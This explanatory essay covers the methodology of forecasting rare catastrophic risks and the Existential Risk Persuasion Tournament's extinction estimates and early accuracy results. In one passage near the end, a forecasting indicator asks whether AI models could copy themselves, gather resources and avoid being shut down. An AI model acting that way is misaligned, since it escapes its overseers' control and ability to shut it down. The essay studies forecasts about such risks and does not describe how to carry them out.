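The usual advice is to start from a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past. The Good Judgment Project's training told volunteers to consider several groups of similar events before looking at the details of a case. This is good advice for common events, but the base rate of a fat-tailed risk can depend on a single event. Mellers and colleagues give the yearly risk of dying in a terrorist attack in the United States as 1 in 3.5 million, based on 1970–2007. In a population of roughly 250 million, that is about 2,700 deaths in 38 years. The attacks of September 11, 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people, so almost the whole base rate comes from one day. An analyst in August 2001 would have calculated a far lower rate.

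When an event has never happened, forecasters can break it into steps. If a disaster requires three things to go wrong, and each has a 10% chance given the ones before it, the disaster has a 0.1% chance. People find 10% easier to judge than 0.1%, but the errors multiply. If the estimate for each step is too high by a factor of two, the result is too high by a factor of eight. Forecasters also have to add up the probabilities of every route to the disaster, and any route they miss is treated as having zero probability.

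Listing the routes to an outcome can bias judgements of its probability in either direction. Karger and colleagues warn that people's estimate for a set of outcomes is often lower than the sum of their estimates for its parts, so asking about each part separately inflates the total. *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* (Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves, 2024) discusses the opposite bias, in which people judge an outcome less likely after learning the low probability of each route to it. The study found that a small group who gave extremely low answers produced much of this effect. Forecasters can reduce both biases by judging each step on its own and using a computer to combine the probabilities.

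The format of a question can affect the answer far more than either bias. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the economist Ezra Karger describes a survey that asked the public how likely humanity is to go extinct by 2100. When asked for a percentage, the typical respondent said 5%. The researchers then showed the same people examples of known small risks, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". The median answer fell to 1 in 15 million, lower by a factor of 750,000.

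The second answer may not be better, even though the respondents had more help. When the researchers removed the smallest examples from the list, several people chose the lowest number left, so they may have meant only "very unlikely". The researchers also changed the examples and the answer format together, so the survey doesn't show which mattered more. As of 2024, nobody had repeated it with superforecasters or experts.

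A simple model explains how percentages can inflate rare events. Zihlmann (2026), in *Compressed Beliefs*, treats a stated probability as a mixture of what the person believes and a default that comes from the question:

stated probability = (1 − w) × belief + w × default

The default is an equal share for each possible answer, so it is 50% for a yes-or-no question. In one experiment, people estimated their chance of coming first in a group of four. Their average estimate was 38% when the options were first and not first, and 22% when they had to divide 100% among all four ranks. The default fell from 50% to 25%, which implies a weight w of about 0.64.

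Even a tiny weight on a default answer can badly distort the probability a person reports for a rare event. If the default is 50% and its weight is 0.02, a person who believes the probability is 1% will report about 2%, and a person who believes it is one in a million will report about 1%.

Zihlmann asks the question with two different defaults, estimates how much weight people give the default, and subtracts its effect. In four sets of data, including sports bets and inflation expectations, the corrected beliefs predicted outcomes better than the stated ones. For small probabilities, however, a slight error in the estimated weight can change the result substantially. If somebody says 2% and the default is 50%, an estimated weight of 0.02 gives a corrected belief of about 1%. If the true weight is 0.03, the corrected belief should be about 0.5%, and if it is 0.04, zero.

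Karger and colleagues recommend the logarithmic score for rare events because it gives forecasters more reason to think about the difference between 1% and 0.01% than the Brier score does. The logarithmic score doesn't reduce the number of questions an evaluator needs, since no score can make up for events that haven't occurred. They reject scores that punish underestimates more than overestimates because they worry this would reward exaggeration. That worry applies only to improper scores, but a proper score, such as Parulekar and Liu's, can also penalize underestimates more heavily.

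Scenarios, which are detailed stories about how a disaster might unfold, are useful for finding weak points, as in a bank's stress test. They are risky as a way to estimate probabilities. People tend to ignore very unlikely events until somebody asks about them and then give them too much weight, and a vivid story is likely to have the same effect. Karger and colleagues suggest training forecasters in simulated worlds, where researchers can work out the true probabilities. (Language models overestimated rare events when researchers tested them in this way.)

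Another option is to test people on small risks with known answers, such as the yearly chance that an American dies of a bee sting. Karger said in 2024 that early results from a few hundred people suggested some ways of asking produced more accurate answers than others. Accuracy on such questions might not carry over to nuclear war, which people have to judge from arguments rather than statistics.

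### The existential-risk tournament

The most ambitious attempt to apply tournaments to extreme risks was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute, co-founded by Tetlock, held from June to October 2022. It had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Morris, 2023). Participants first made forecasts alone and then debated in online teams, which at first contained only superforecasters or only experts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that they discussed 59 questions and typically spent dozens of hours on them.

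If humanity went extinct by 2100, nobody would be left to pay the forecasters who had predicted it. The organisers therefore paid participants for accuracy on short-term questions, for persuasive explanations, and for correctly predicting other participants' answers.

They defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) gives the headline medians, and the rows on single causes come from the same tournament:

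| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |

Months of debate changed little. AI experts initially put the probability of extinction caused by AI at 6%, and superforecasters put it at 0.5%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' figure was still about eight times the superforecasters', compared with 12 times at the start. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when the outcome is unlikely to embarrass them soon.

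The experts were not a random sample of their fields. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about human extinction, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. People who gave a high risk for one cause tended to give high risks for the others too, which suggests that their answers reflected a general sense of the world's fragility as much as knowledge of any one threat.

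Participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower risk estimates. This is weak evidence that the lower estimates are right, because if most participants think a risk is small, anyone who shares that view can predict the others well by assuming they agree.

The organisers had hoped to settle some of the disagreement with early-warning indicators, which are short-term questions whose answers should change people's minds about the long term. An indicator works only if the two camps expect different results, and on many of the tournament's questions they expected the same ones. In a follow-up project, 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics searched for better indicators. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the best one would be expected to narrow a gap of roughly 20 percentage points by only about 1.

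One indicator was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI models could copy themselves, gather resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave this a 1% chance and said it would raise their estimate of the risk tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%. To be consistent, they should lower their estimate only to about 0.09% if it doesn't happen. The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer, with medians of 30% and 40% for a very bad outcome from AI, so much of the disagreement was about timing.

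### The first results

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 forecasts had known answers, a count that probably treats different dates for the same question separately. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of the educated public. Individual experts and superforecasters didn't beat a rule that assumes nothing will change or one that extends the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it still didn't beat the trend rule.

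Both groups underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. On three other AI tests, the superforecasters gave the actual results probabilities of 7–20%, and the experts 21–44%. Multiplying each group's four probabilities together favours the experts by about 65 to 1, but this greatly overstates the evidence because the four results all reflect the same rapid progress and so aren't independent. The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the actual figure was 0.01 million.

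Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with views about extinction, so the results don't show which group to believe about the long term. The questions are also a poor test of how well people judge small probabilities. Many concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, so any low forecast scored well on them, and 38 questions are far fewer than the 240 needed to tell 1% from 3%.

Waiting for the outcome won't settle the main disagreement either. The experts gave humanity a 94% chance of surviving to 2100, and the superforecasters gave it 99%. Survival would favour the superforecasters' estimate by odds of only 1.05 to 1.
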